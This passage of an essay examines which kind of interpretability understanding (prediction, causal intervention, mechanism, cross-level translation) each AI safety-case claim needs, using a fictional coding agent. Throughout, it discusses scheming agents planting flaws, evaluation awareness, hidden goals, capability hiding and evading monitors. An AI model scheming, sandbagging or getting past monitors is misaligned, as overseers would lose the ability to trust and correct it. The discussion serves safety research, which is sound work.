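# What kind of understanding an interpretability result gives, and what kind a safety case needs

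## Safety cases, model internals and four kinds of understanding

Interpretability research studies the numbers an AI model computes between reading a prompt and writing a reply, to learn how the model produces its behaviour. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Interpretability comes from machine learning and safety cases from nuclear engineering, and the two practices had little to do with each other for most of their history. AI developers and public officials now cite interpretability results as reasons to think a model is safe. Whether a result supports that conclusion depends on the kind of understanding it gives. Understanding includes several abilities, and people often have one without another. For example, a person may be able to predict what a model will do without knowing how to change it,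 or change it without knowing how it works.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", showing that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. AI researchers borrowed this definition from the British Ministry of Defence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The practice later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and more recently to AI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research agenda in 2024. Its researchers have since written sample arguments, including one that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities.

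A safety case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument that connects them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, use the example of a fictional firm, RobotCorp, which makes robots that share a workspace with people and wants an AI agent to write its product code. They consider the danger of scheming, meaning that the agent covertly pursues its own aims. In a much simplified version, the claim would be that the agent will not sabotage RobotCorp's code under the firm's review procedures. The evidence might be a thousand test tasks in which the agent had the chance to plant a flaw and never did. For this evidence to support the claim, someone has to argue that the tests resemble the real work, that the reviewers would have caught a planted flaw, and that the agent behaves in use as it does in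 tests.

A defeater is a reason why the argument might fail even though the evidence is accurate. The obvious one here is evaluation awareness. The agent may recognise that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this among the main reasons why a record of good outputs cannot establish how a model will behave once deployed. It is also one of the main reasons for looking at internals, because a trustworthy agent and one that behaves well only because it suspects a test can produce the same outputs.

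People new to safety cases tend to leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticize one published framework in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) makes the more general point that assurance is more than a collection of tests and documents. It also suggests asking what any interpretability result leaves outside its scope. A diagram of a model's internals is evidence, but the safety case still needs an argument to show what it is evidence for.

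Feakins and colleagues observe that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not only because it did not crash on its test flights. They fault AI safety cases for relying too heavily on tests at the end. The criticism is fair, but AI developers also face a deeper difficulty that older industries largely escape, which is that they have no document comparable to an aircraft maker's design. The developer of a neural network chooses the architecture, the data and the training procedure, but training produces the mechanism without anyone having designed it. Interpretability is an attempt to recover something like the missing design afterwards.

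The original purpose of safety cases gives one reason to want the drawings even when the tests go well. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, draws on the principles of British nuclear regulation to conclude that a case exists to demonstrate and communicate understanding, and that the people who accept a risk should grasp it well enough to answer for it. He worries that a case can be well organised and fluent while nobody involved understands the system. He cites the illusion of explanatory depth, a known bias in which people feel sure they understand something until they are asked to explain it step by step. Barrett and colleagues propose examining decision-makers on whether they can reason with the case, explain it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They have devised tests for this but have not yet given them to anyone. The tests concern what the decision-maker understands,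 while interpretability bears on the prior question of what anybody knows about the model, since researchers cannot pass on an understanding they do not have.

### The parts of a model that researchers study

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Training fixes the model's weights, which are the numbers it uses to compute other numbers, called activations, for each input. At a given layer and token, the activations form a list of *d* numbers, written **h**, which is a point in a space of *d* dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector **v** of length one, and the dot product **v**·**h** measures how far the activations lie along it. Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

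A feature is, loosely, whatever in the activations stands for a concept, but researchers define the term differently. Barez and colleagues reserve it for a structure that both predicts the concept's presence and has a causal role in its expression, whereas Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply it to any subspace, meaningful or not. "A deception feature" in a safety case could therefore refer to a structure that predicts deception and helps cause it, or to a subspace that may have no meaning. Single neurons are rarely clean features, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The leading hypothesis is that models store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts must overlap.

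Five tools recur throughout the literature.

- A *probe* is a small classifier trained on activations to detect a property. In the usual form it learns a vector **w** and a constant *b* from labelled examples, and turns **w**·**h** + *b* into a probability that the property is present.
- A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them, **h** ≈ Σ *a*ᵢ**f**ᵢ, with most of the *a*ᵢ equal to zero. Researchers then look at the texts on which each entry is active and try to name it.
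- *Steering* adds or removes a direction while the model runs, for example by replacing **h** with **h** + α**v**, in order to change what the model does.
- *Ablation* takes out a component or a direction to see what goes wrong without it. For a single direction this means replacing **h** with **h** − (**v**·**h**)**v**.
- A *circuit* is a part of the model's computation drawn as a graph. The nodes are components or features, the edges show how information flows between them, and together they contribute to some behaviour.

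### Four kinds of understanding

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical ends such as controlling it. This is a sensible description of the goal, but it doesn't separate kinds of understanding that need to be distinguished when grading results. Joshi and colleagues describe a familiar disappointment in which a probe detects a concept with high accuracy, but steering the model along the same direction doesn't reliably change its behaviour. A researcher with these results understands something about the model, but we still need to specify what.

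*Prediction* means knowing from internal signals, with a measured error rate, what a model will do or whether an output has some property. It doesn't require a theory of causes. A barometer is useful to someone who knows nothing about air pressure, as long as it works where they use it. Similarly, an interpretability result can be relied on only within its *scope*, meaning the model version, inputs and conditions for which it has been shown to hold.

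*Causal intervention* means showing that a change to an internal state changes the behaviour in a definite way. Its philosophical source is James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003). On Woodward's account, roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, where the intervention must affect Y only through X. That last requirement is hard to meet in a neural network because concepts overlap in the activations. Pushing along a direction labelled with one concept may disturb several others, and the behaviour may change because of those instead.

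*Mechanistic explanation* is an account of which parts of the model produce a behaviour and how they work together to do so. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave the classic statement in "Thinking about Mechanisms" (2000), which is mainly about biology. They define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly bring about some change from a starting condition to an end. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that AI researchers should adopt the same approach. They illustrate its value with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which would classify an apple as a phone if somebody stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this. Researchers then found units inside CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name. That finding made the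 mistake easier to explain, and to anticipate in new images, than a list of past errors would have.

An explanation of this sort has to match the model's steps as well as its outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the stages of the explanation correspond to what the model computes at each layer. An explanation can have the first without the second, because different computations can produce the same outputs. But an explanation doesn't have to capture everything. Bloomfield borrows from the philosopher Catherine Elgin the idea that useful understanding always involves simplification, and that a simplification can be "true enough" for its purpose. What an explanation leaves out is its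 *remainder*, and whether the remainder matters depends on the claim being made.

*Cross-level translation* is a tested mapping from activations or circuits to higher-level descriptions such as concepts, beliefs, plans or goals. The idea draws on the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that anyone studying an information-processing machine must explain it at three levels: what it computes and why, what representations and algorithm it uses, and how its hardware carries out the algorithm. In *Vision* (1982), Marr illustrated the levels with a cash register. It computes addition. Its algorithm might be the one children learn, which adds the last digits first and carries when the sum exceeds nine, and its hardware might be metal wheels or a chip. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that neural networks are an odd case because researchers know essentially everything about the lowest level, down to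 each multiplication, but still lack explanations at the two levels above it.

Marr's levels correspond only roughly to the last two kinds of understanding. A mechanistic explanation of a network is mostly at the level of the algorithm, and Marr's scheme as it stands does not include beliefs or goals. Its contribution is the idea that one machine can have several correct descriptions at once, and that somebody has to show how they fit together. "The model believes that it is being tested" is a high-level description. To justify it, a researcher must identify the internal states that make it true and check that they behave as such a belief should.

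This fourfold sort is one way of organising evidence, not an agreed standard, and others use different divisions. In Sharkey and colleagues' division, some researchers start from a network's parts and investigate what each one does, while others start from a human concept and look for the parts that match it. Barez and colleagues place methods on a spectrum from correlational to causal evidence, and warn that the claim that an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than the claim to have identified the mechanism behind it.

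The most developed rival is the one Joshi and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a ladder with three rungs. They work it through on refusal, a model's habit of declining harmful requests:

| Rung | Question about refusal | What an answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations go along with refusing? | One can read refusal off this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer alters refusal under the tested conditions |
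| Counterfactual | On this one prompt, where the model wrongly complied, what change would have made it refuse? | That change would have worked on this occasion |

Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. This rule is stricter than anything in the fourfold classification, and a reader assessing a single experiment may well prefer the ladder. But the ladder has no separate rung for the step from describing circuits to attributing goals, and safety arguments about hidden intentions depend on that step. The four kinds of understanding do not form a ladder either. Barez and colleagues note that even correctly identifying a mechanism and testing it causally does not guarantee reliable control of the behaviour, so researchers can have the third kind of understanding, of mechanism, without reliable control, which is the second.

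### One sum, taken four ways

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024, can add 36 and 59 without writing out any working. Anthropic's interpretability team studied how it does this in two papers, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The team traced the computation through a stand-in for the model that is easier to interpret, then checked the findings by intervening on Haiku itself. To learn what each feature responds to, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where the feature was active. In their notation, "_6" means any number ending in 6, and "~92" means a number near 92.

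Prediction is the easiest kind of understanding to imagine here. Ameisen and colleagues cite work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found small subspaces of a model's activations that correlate closely with a number's size and with its remainder on division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Somebody could use signals like these to train a probe to predict, before the model writes anything, that the answer will end in 5, and could measure how often the probe is wrong. One feature already comes close to providing this prediction. It is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and Lindsey and colleagues found that it is also active outside arithmetic exercises. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted 38 or 39 minutes was about to end at minute 45. In academic references, it was active where adding a journal's volume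 number, 36, to the year before its founding, 1959, gives 1995.

But a probe predicts only the property it was trained to predict. Given a line of code that multiplies (4 + 5) by 3, the model correctly answers 27. The features for 4 + 5 are still active and by default push towards writing "9", while other features indicate that the sum is a step in a longer problem. A probe for whether the model has added 4 and 5 would be right about this prompt, but a probe for whether it is about to write "9" might use much the same features and be wrong.

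To find out what the signals do, the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6" by setting them to the negative of their original value. The model confidently answered 98, keeping the tens digit and giving the last digit that 9 + 9 would produce. When they suppressed "ends in 9" instead, the model answered 91. The interventions show that these features control the last digit. Using the remaining digit twice would explain the first answer but not the second, since 6 + 6 would give 92, and Ameisen and colleagues caution against relying on such interpretations. In a more controlled experiment with the journal reference, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for "_6 + _9" with the one for "_9 + _9", and the predicted year moved from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the final digit.

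The mechanistic explanation is an account of how the parts work together. The model uses parallel routes. One estimates the rough size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. Another works out only the last digit, getting 5 from 6 and 9. Ameisen and colleagues also identify a route of middling precision. The routes then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

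The explanation also accounts for why the model needs "lookup" features such as "_6 + _9" as an intermediate stage. Suppose a single feature could detect every pair of numbers that adds up to 5. Before its threshold applies, the feature's response to a pair is a contribution *g* from the first number plus a contribution *k* from the second, with any constant absorbed into one of them. The feature is active when this total is above zero. To detect both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it needs *g*(1) + *k*(4) and *g*(2) + *k*(3) to be positive. Adding these and regrouping gives *g*(1) + *k*(3) plus *g*(2) + *k*(4), so at least one of those two sums must be positive as well. The feature is therefore also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. No feature of this type can recognise a sum in one step, so the model has to go through narrower combinations first, which neither a probe nor a steering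 experiment would have revealed.

The account is incomplete. The method holds fixed the process by which the model moves information between tokens, so it does not explain why the two numbers come together at the equals sign. It also does not explain how the model works out that a journal reference calls for addition. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they publish are the successes. The account is probably true enough to explain how this model reaches 95, but not to support a claim about everything the model might do.

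The example raises a problem for translation. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, then asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. This is the algorithm from Marr's cash register, and it is a clear, correct way to add the two numbers. But when the researchers traced the one-word answer in that same conversation, they found that the model had used a different method. The features were the same as before, with a rough estimate of the sum's size where the school method has a carried 1.

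The model's account is right at Marr's highest level, since the model does add the numbers. It is also partly right about the last digit, because something inside the model does take 6 and 9 to a 5. But it is wrong about the tens. In the school method, the tens digit depends on whether the ones column carries a 1. The answer 98 cannot rule out that method, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. But carrying would link the last-digit route to the rough-size route, and the researchers found little sign of a link. When they suppressed the last-digit route, the features for "a sum near 92" stayed mostly intact, and when they suppressed the rough-size route, the last-digit features were unaffected.

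Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary of the two papers, suggests why the model's explanation of its arithmetic may not match its method. The model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but it learned to do arithmetic separately, without such guidance. If that is right, there is no particular reason for the explanation to match the method. "It estimates the total and looks up the last digit separately" is a better description of what happens inside the model, but supporting it for two-digit sums in one model took two papers of tracing and intervention.

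## Working out what each safety claim needs

It took two papers of tracing and intervention to establish one fact about how a model adds, and no safety case depends on that fact. A developer preparing a safety case should find out which kind of understanding each claim requires before trying to obtain it. Some claims require much less than a mechanistic explanation, and at least one requires more.

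### Four types of safety argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments a developer might give into four types, which they introduce with a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), he is in jail (control), he does not steal (trustworthiness), or the head of the security firm vouches that it is safe (deference). Feakins and colleagues criticize the scheme but note that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute built their sample arguments directly on it.

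An inability argument about an AI system relies on proxy tasks. A red team, a group that thinks like an attacker, lists the ways the system could cause a disaster and designs harmless tasks that any system capable of the disaster should also be able to do. If the system fails these tasks even after training on them, the developer concludes that it lacks the ability. A control argument has the same structure but takes account of restrictions on the system, such as a second model that monitors it. The developer assumes that an untrusted system will use its best strategy for getting round these restrictions. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could do harm but claims that it won't, because it has some property, such as obeying the developer's rules, that will persist in use. A deference argument relies on the judgement of an AI adviser, so it needs a trustworthiness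 argument about the adviser.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to work through the types of argument in this order as AI systems grew more powerful. Inability arguments would stop working early, because a system that could do half of an economy's mental work would probably have some dangerous abilities. Developers can base inability and control arguments largely on what a system does, but behaviour is a poorer guide to trustworthiness because of evaluation awareness.

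The kind of understanding needed has to be assessed claim by claim, because the type of an argument does not settle it. For example, a control argument that relies on a watchdog model includes the claim that the watchdog is reliable, and Clymer and colleagues point out that this claim needs its own trustworthiness argument.

### Writing the claim out

"The monitor works" is too vague to check. RobotCorp, the fictional robot maker with an AI coding agent, might state its full claim as "From January to June, on RobotCorp's product code, the monitor will flag at least 95% of the flaws that version 4 of the agent tries to plant, and at most 1% of its honest changes." *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists objectives, arguments, evidence and scope as the components of a safety case. Writing the claim out in full fixes the objective and scope before anyone looks for evidence.

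The next step is to identify the claim's form. Let *S* be the set of situations in scope. A claim can be about *this case*, meaning one event that has happened; *most cases*, meaning failures make up no more than a stated share of *S*; *all cases*, meaning there is no failure anywhere in *S*; or *none*, meaning that things of some kind, such as hidden goals, don't exist. "All" and "none" are logically interchangeable, since "no input leads the agent to sabotage code" is equivalent to "on every input, the agent does not sabotage code". In practice, what matters is what a researcher would have to check. Researchers can sample inputs, but they can't sample the goals a model might have, because nobody has a list of them.

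Each safety claim also needs to state its scope, including the period for which it is meant to hold. For arguments about AI agents, *Accountable partial understanding* recommends also tracking both changes in the assumptions and events that would invalidate them, since agents may change too fast for people to update the case by hand.

Finally, the developer asks what somebody would have to know for the claim to be justified. One way to find out is to suppose that the claim is false despite the same evidence, and work out how that could have happened. The claim needs at least enough understanding to rule that explanation out. Barrett and colleagues similarly judge understanding by whether it is enough for the decision at hand. They ask the decision-maker to keep a register of what he or she does not understand and to judge whether it matters.

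### Monitors, tests, incidents and new inputs

If RobotCorp's monitor did well in trials but the claim about it is false, then either there were too few trials or they were unlike the agent's real attempts at sabotage. Measuring the error rate on enough realistic attempts would rule this out, so the claim needs only prediction. It doesn't need an explanation of why a probe's signal accompanies sabotage, as long as the signal continues to do so within the scope. It is difficult to make the attempts realistic. A control argument assumes that the agent will do its best to get past the monitor, so the trials must include attempts to do so. Clymer and colleagues suggest training the model to evade the interpretability tool and seeing whether it succeeds. This makes the measurement harder, but it still doesn't require an account of the mechanism.

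To claim that evaluation awareness has not distorted the test results is to claim that the agent would have behaved much the same if it had not recognised the tests as tests. Establishing this requires causal intervention. A probe that detects recognition isn't enough, because the agent may recognise a test and behave no differently. A researcher has to remove the recognition and see whether the behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the result counts only if the intervention works, which the researcher can check by trying it on a model known to behave better when tested. The researcher also needs some evidence that the state in question is recognition of a test and not, for instance, general caution. RobotCorp could avoid all this if it could make tests that the agent couldn't tell from real work, but that becomes harder as models improve.

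Suppose the agent deleted a customer's database, and RobotCorp claims it did so because it mistook the database for a test copy. If investigators have kept the inputs, the model's weights and the random settings, they can rerun the event, which air crash investigators cannot do. They can then change the suspected state in that run and see whether the deletion still happens. An average effect over many runs would not be enough, because the claim is about a single incident, and a state that causes nine deletions in ten may have had nothing to do with this one. The method can miss a cause when a second state would have produced the same deletion anyway, so investigators should also try changing the suspected states together.

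None of this requires a full mechanistic explanation unless the claim specifies how the mistake led to the deletion. But after identifying the cause of an incident, companies usually also claim to have fixed it, which is a claim about most or all future cases. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that such a repair needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects from intervening on it, and clear criteria for success and failure. Many proposed features don't meet these requirements. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, the same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several different features may appear to drive a single behaviour.

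Whether good behaviour will hold on untested inputs depends on how those inputs differ from the tested ones. If RobotCorp draws its tests at random from the agent's real work, and the work stays the same, ordinary statistics will support a claim about most cases. Clymer and colleagues describe two ways this inference can fail. A *black swan* is an input so rare that it never appears in testing but does appear in use. A *distribution shift* is a systematic difference between testing and use. For example, users as a group may put far more effort into tricking a system than its testers did, or a system's preferences may drift when it runs longer than any test.

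An error rate measured before the inputs shift is weak evidence of how the model will behave afterwards. Extending the safety claim to the new inputs requires knowing which input features the good behaviour depends on, and a mechanistic explanation can provide that. The finding about CLIP did this by showing why written labels could mislead the model. Whatever the explanation leaves out must also be small enough that it is unlikely to determine the model's behaviour on the new inputs.

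It may be easier to change the claim. Clymer and colleagues consider black swans a fundamental barrier to showing that every copy of an AI system will always behave well. They prefer claims that allow for individual failures, just as a car with independent brakes on each wheel can lose one and still stop. The developer then only has to show that failures are unlikely to coincide, and can focus on what might cause many at once. They also recommend expanding a system's use in small steps, so that developers have a chance to notice if scattered failures become more common. Gradual release gives much less protection against a system that is waiting for a good moment to misbehave.

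### Claims that something is absent

An absence claim is a claim that a model has no property of some kind, such as a dangerous ability or a hidden harmful goal. The usual evidence for one is a search that found nothing, and this is good evidence only if the search would probably have found the thing had it been there. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, assess how well evidence discriminates with measures such as one due to the statistician I. J. Good:

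log [ P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*) ]

Let the claim *C* be "the model has no hidden harmful goal" and the evidence *E* be "the search found nothing". Write *d* for the chance that the search detects such a goal if there is one, and *f* for the chance of a false alarm if there is none. The ratio inside the brackets is then (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*), and the clean search multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by that amount. If false alarms are negligible, the odds rise tenfold when *d* is 0.9 but only by a quarter when *d* is 0.2. We therefore can't tell how strongly the clean search supports the claim without knowing *d*.

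A test record with no failures can lower confidence in a safety claim. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled an expert assessing whether a safety system fails less than once in a thousand demands. The system goes through 17,921 tests, and a checker that may itself be faulty reports no failures. Under the beliefs assigned to this expert, a sound checker should have reported about seven failures, while a faulty one would report none. The expert's doubt about the checker therefore rises from under 1% to about 47%. Because a faulty checker in this example tends to go with a faulty specification, and so with a bad system, confidence in the safety claim falls from 99.6% to 66.8%. Littlewood and Wright leave open whether real experts hold beliefs that would have this effect. But an interpretability tool that has never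 found a hidden goal in any model should prompt some of the same suspicion that the tool is faulty.

A safety case may claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability and is not hiding it. The second half is strictly redundant, because a model can't hide an ability it lacks, but people add it because hiding is the obvious alternative explanation when a model fails a test. To rule out hiding, researchers need an intervention that would reveal a hidden ability. Clymer and colleagues consider supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on human demonstrations of the task, the best available. It can fail if the model would do the task differently from the demonstrators, if the training goes wrong, if there are too few examples, or if an advanced model resists the training. They add that researchers don't have a good understanding of when the method works.

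This claim therefore needs at least causal intervention, with a known rate of success at drawing out abilities the model really has. It doesn't need an explanation of how the model would perform the task. Since researchers can fine-tune a model without examining its internals, the claim may not need an interpretability result, although steering could be a second way to draw out a hidden ability. Developers can also leave a margin of safety by testing easier versions of the task. A model that can't manage the simplest steps of a cyberattack is more reassuring than one that fails only at the last step.

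The claim that a model has no hidden harmful goal is harder to support, because researchers have no large collection of models known to have developed such goals by themselves. In principle, prediction would be enough here too. If researchers had a hundred such models and a hundred that had not developed harmful goals, they could measure how well a detector told the two groups apart, and rely on it without knowing what a goal consists of inside a model. They do have model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, but a detector that works on those may not work on goals that arise in other ways.

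Without a measured value of *d*, researchers need some other reason to think a harmful goal would show up. They would need a cross-level translation, to know what a goal looks like in the activations, and a mechanistic explanation complete enough that the unexplained remainder could not contain a harmful goal. Clymer and colleagues imagine finding the internal state that represents a model's belief about whether it is safe to misbehave, and amplifying it. If the model then misbehaves, it was probably only pretending to be well behaved. If it still behaves well, the researchers may have amplified the wrong state. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability tools may lack the resolution to find what researchers are looking for.

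They also propose a way round the problem. A model can keep up a pretence of being safe only if it can reliably tell real opportunities from traps, so it's enough to show that it can't. This replaces a claim about the model's goals with one about its capabilities, which is easier to support. But the argument works best for weak models, since a useful agent needs to understand a good deal about its own situation.

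| Claim | Argument it serves | Form | Least understanding needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor will catch a behaviour | Control | Most cases | Prediction, with error rates that cover attempts at evasion |
| Evaluation awareness has not distorted the test results | Any argument that relies on tests | Most cases | Causal intervention on a state that demonstrably tracks recognition of tests |
| An incident had a given cause | Control or trustworthiness, when a developer claims a repair | This case | Causal intervention in the recorded run |
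| Good behaviour will hold on untested inputs | Trustworthiness | Most or all cases | Prediction if the inputs resemble the tests and the claim is about most cases; otherwise mechanistic explanation with a small remainder |
| The model lacks a capability and is not hiding it | Inability | None | Causal intervention with a known success rate at revealing hidden abilities |
| The model has no hidden harmful goal | Trustworthiness or deference | None | Cross-level translation, and mechanistic explanation that leaves no room for such a goal |

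These are minimum requirements, and some are open to dispute. For example, one could argue that "recognition of a test" already attributes a belief to the model, so the second claim needs a full cross-level translation.

### Why a deeper result is not always a better one

A deeper kind of result in the table does not substitute for a shallower one. Seismologists know a great deal about how strain builds up along a fault and how the fault slips, but they can't predict the day of an earthquake. Similarly, even if the account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers is correct, nobody could work out the model's error rate on invoices from it. If RobotCorp replaced a well-tested probe with a correct diagram of the circuit that produces sabotage, it would understand the agent better but might catch less sabotage. Knowing the mechanism can help with monitoring by giving a reason to expect a probe's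 error rate to hold in new conditions, but somebody still has to measure that rate.

### Gaps in kind and gaps in scope

An interpretability result can fall short of a claim in two ways. It has a *gap in scope* when it provides the right kind of understanding, but for a different model version, other inputs or other conditions. It has a *gap in kind* when it doesn't provide the kind of understanding the claim needs. The gap is one of scope if the claim would follow once the same experiment was repeated without error on the right model version, across every input and condition the claim covers.

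Lee and colleagues mention a refusal feature that researchers found in a model's activations on chat text but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. This is a gap in scope, so studying web text as well would show where the feature works and where it does not. By contrast, even a probe that detected deception perfectly on every input would not show that removing the state it reads would make the model honest. More data of the same sort would not establish that claim, because testing it requires an intervention.

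Some gaps that seem to need a different kind of evidence are gaps in scope, which testing on a wider range of inputs can close. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data contain no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. One of its neurons makes the model choose a masculine word in Spanish. The neuron might respond to doctors, in which case the model is inferring gender from profession, or it might respond to men. Data like the training data can't distinguish between these two readings, but sentences about female doctors and male nurses could.

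A developer can close a gap in scope by testing more widely or by restricting the model's use to what the tests covered. Restricting use doesn't close a gap in kind, which requires a different experiment or a different claim. A gap in scope can also reopen when the developer releases a new version, because a result about version 4 of RobotCorp's agent may not hold for version 5.

### Reliability without understanding

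One may object that reliability has never required understanding mechanisms. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and why lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Plausible theories about mechanisms have also misled people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. On this view, developers should test their systems carefully and stop worrying about what goes on inside.

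The objection is right about the monitoring claim, and about any claim about most cases in a setting the developer can sample. It is less convincing elsewhere. A clinical trial is an intervention, so it provides more than prediction. When patients respond to simply being treated, researchers can also give some of them a placebo without telling them which pill they have, but it is much harder to keep a capable model from working out that it is being tested.

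Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, replies more generally that every estimate of error rests on assumptions, including that future cases will resemble past ones. An ordinary scientific theory usually states where it applies in measurable terms, so its users know when to withhold a prediction. The limits of a neural network's competence are much harder to state, because nobody knows exactly which features it has learned. Some image classifiers make mistakes with more than 99% confidence on pictures that people can't tell apart from ones the classifiers get right. Scorzato concludes that a plausible assessment of any model's reliability requires interpretability.

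That conclusion is too strong. Scorzato himself allows that a network needs no such assessment when an independent check follows, as when a laboratory tests the drugs that a network suggests. A random sample of real work also gives evidence about the rest of that work, provided the work doesn't change. But the reply does hold for inputs unlike the tested ones, and for claims that something is absent when nobody can measure how often a search would find it. Interpretability may not supply what is missing in those cases. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are adequate for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

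### Adding up weak evidence

Another objection is that no single result has to carry a claim. A probe, a steering experiment and a partial circuit may each be weak, but three weak reasons can amount to a strong one. Sometimes they do. Bloomfield and Rushby picture all the ways in which a claim might be false as an area, and each piece of evidence as covering part of it. For two pieces, *A* and *B*, confidence in the claim is the area they cover together:

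conf(*A*) + conf(*B*) − conf(*A* and *B*)

If two methods fail independently, combining them amounts to multiplying the doubts. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an analysis of the code gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. If assessors are only 90% confident that the methods are adequately diverse and independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the 99.5% by that figure and get 89.5%. This seems too harsh, since testing alone gave 95%, but it shows how much of the gain came from assuming independence.

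When one piece of evidence covers only what another already covers, the two together support a claim no more than the stronger one does alone. This overlap matters most when the evidence is weak. Two pieces that each give 49% confidence in a claim give about 74% together if they are independent, 49% if they overlap completely, and 98% if they cover entirely different concerns. A developer who doesn't know how they overlap can't say whether the claim is more likely true than false.

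Littlewood and Wright found a similar pattern in a more detailed model that combined an argument from testing with one from formal proof. In one example, each argument alone left a doubt of 12%, and together they left 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4%, but the actual figure was higher because a mistake in the specification could undermine both the proof and the checker that judged the tests. In another example, testing alone gave 99.96% confidence, and adding a successful proof reduced it to 96.7%, even though the proof was itself favourable evidence.

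If a claim needs every piece of evidence to hold, each piece adds a way for the claim to fail. Suppose a probe has to find the right state, a steering experiment has to show that the state affects behaviour, and a further test has to show that the effect persists in use. If we have 90% confidence in each and our doubts are independent, our confidence in the whole claim is about 73%. Results of different kinds often combine like this, because each supplies something the others can't. Three probes may make a prediction more certain, but even together they can't show what an intervention would do.

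Developers can directly check whether monitors miss attacks independently. Clymer and colleagues suggest training watchdog models on different data so that they make different mistakes, then testing whether they do. If two monitors each miss a tenth of attacks and their misses are independent, about one attack in a hundred should get past both, and a developer can count how often that happens. Developers have no comparable count for hidden goals. Several tools may all find nothing in a model, but if researchers validated them all on the same few model organisms, every tool could miss a natural goal that differs from the trained ones.

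## Judging a result that predicts behaviour

RobotCorp's claim about its monitor needs only prediction, with a measured error rate. Predictions from a model's internals usually come from a linear probe. Researchers can also predict behaviour with methods that turn activations into text, but probes are simpler, and developers already use them in products. Problems with a probe usually come from the examples researchers train and test it on, or from how they report the results, rather than from its mathematics.

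### From activations to an alarm

To train a probe, researchers collect transcripts and label each one *y* = 1 if it has the property they want to detect and *y* = 0 if it doesn't. They run the model on every transcript and record the activations at one layer, often near the middle. Each token has its own activation vector, so they also need a rule for combining tokens. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, mostly read only the last token. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, take as one baseline a probe that averages over all *n* tokens:

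*s* = *b* + (1/*n*) Σⱼ **w**·**h**ⱼ  and  *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*))

Here *s* is the transcript's score and *p* is the probability the probe gives to the property. Training leaves the model's own weights alone and adjusts **w** and *b* to minimise the sum, over all the training transcripts, of
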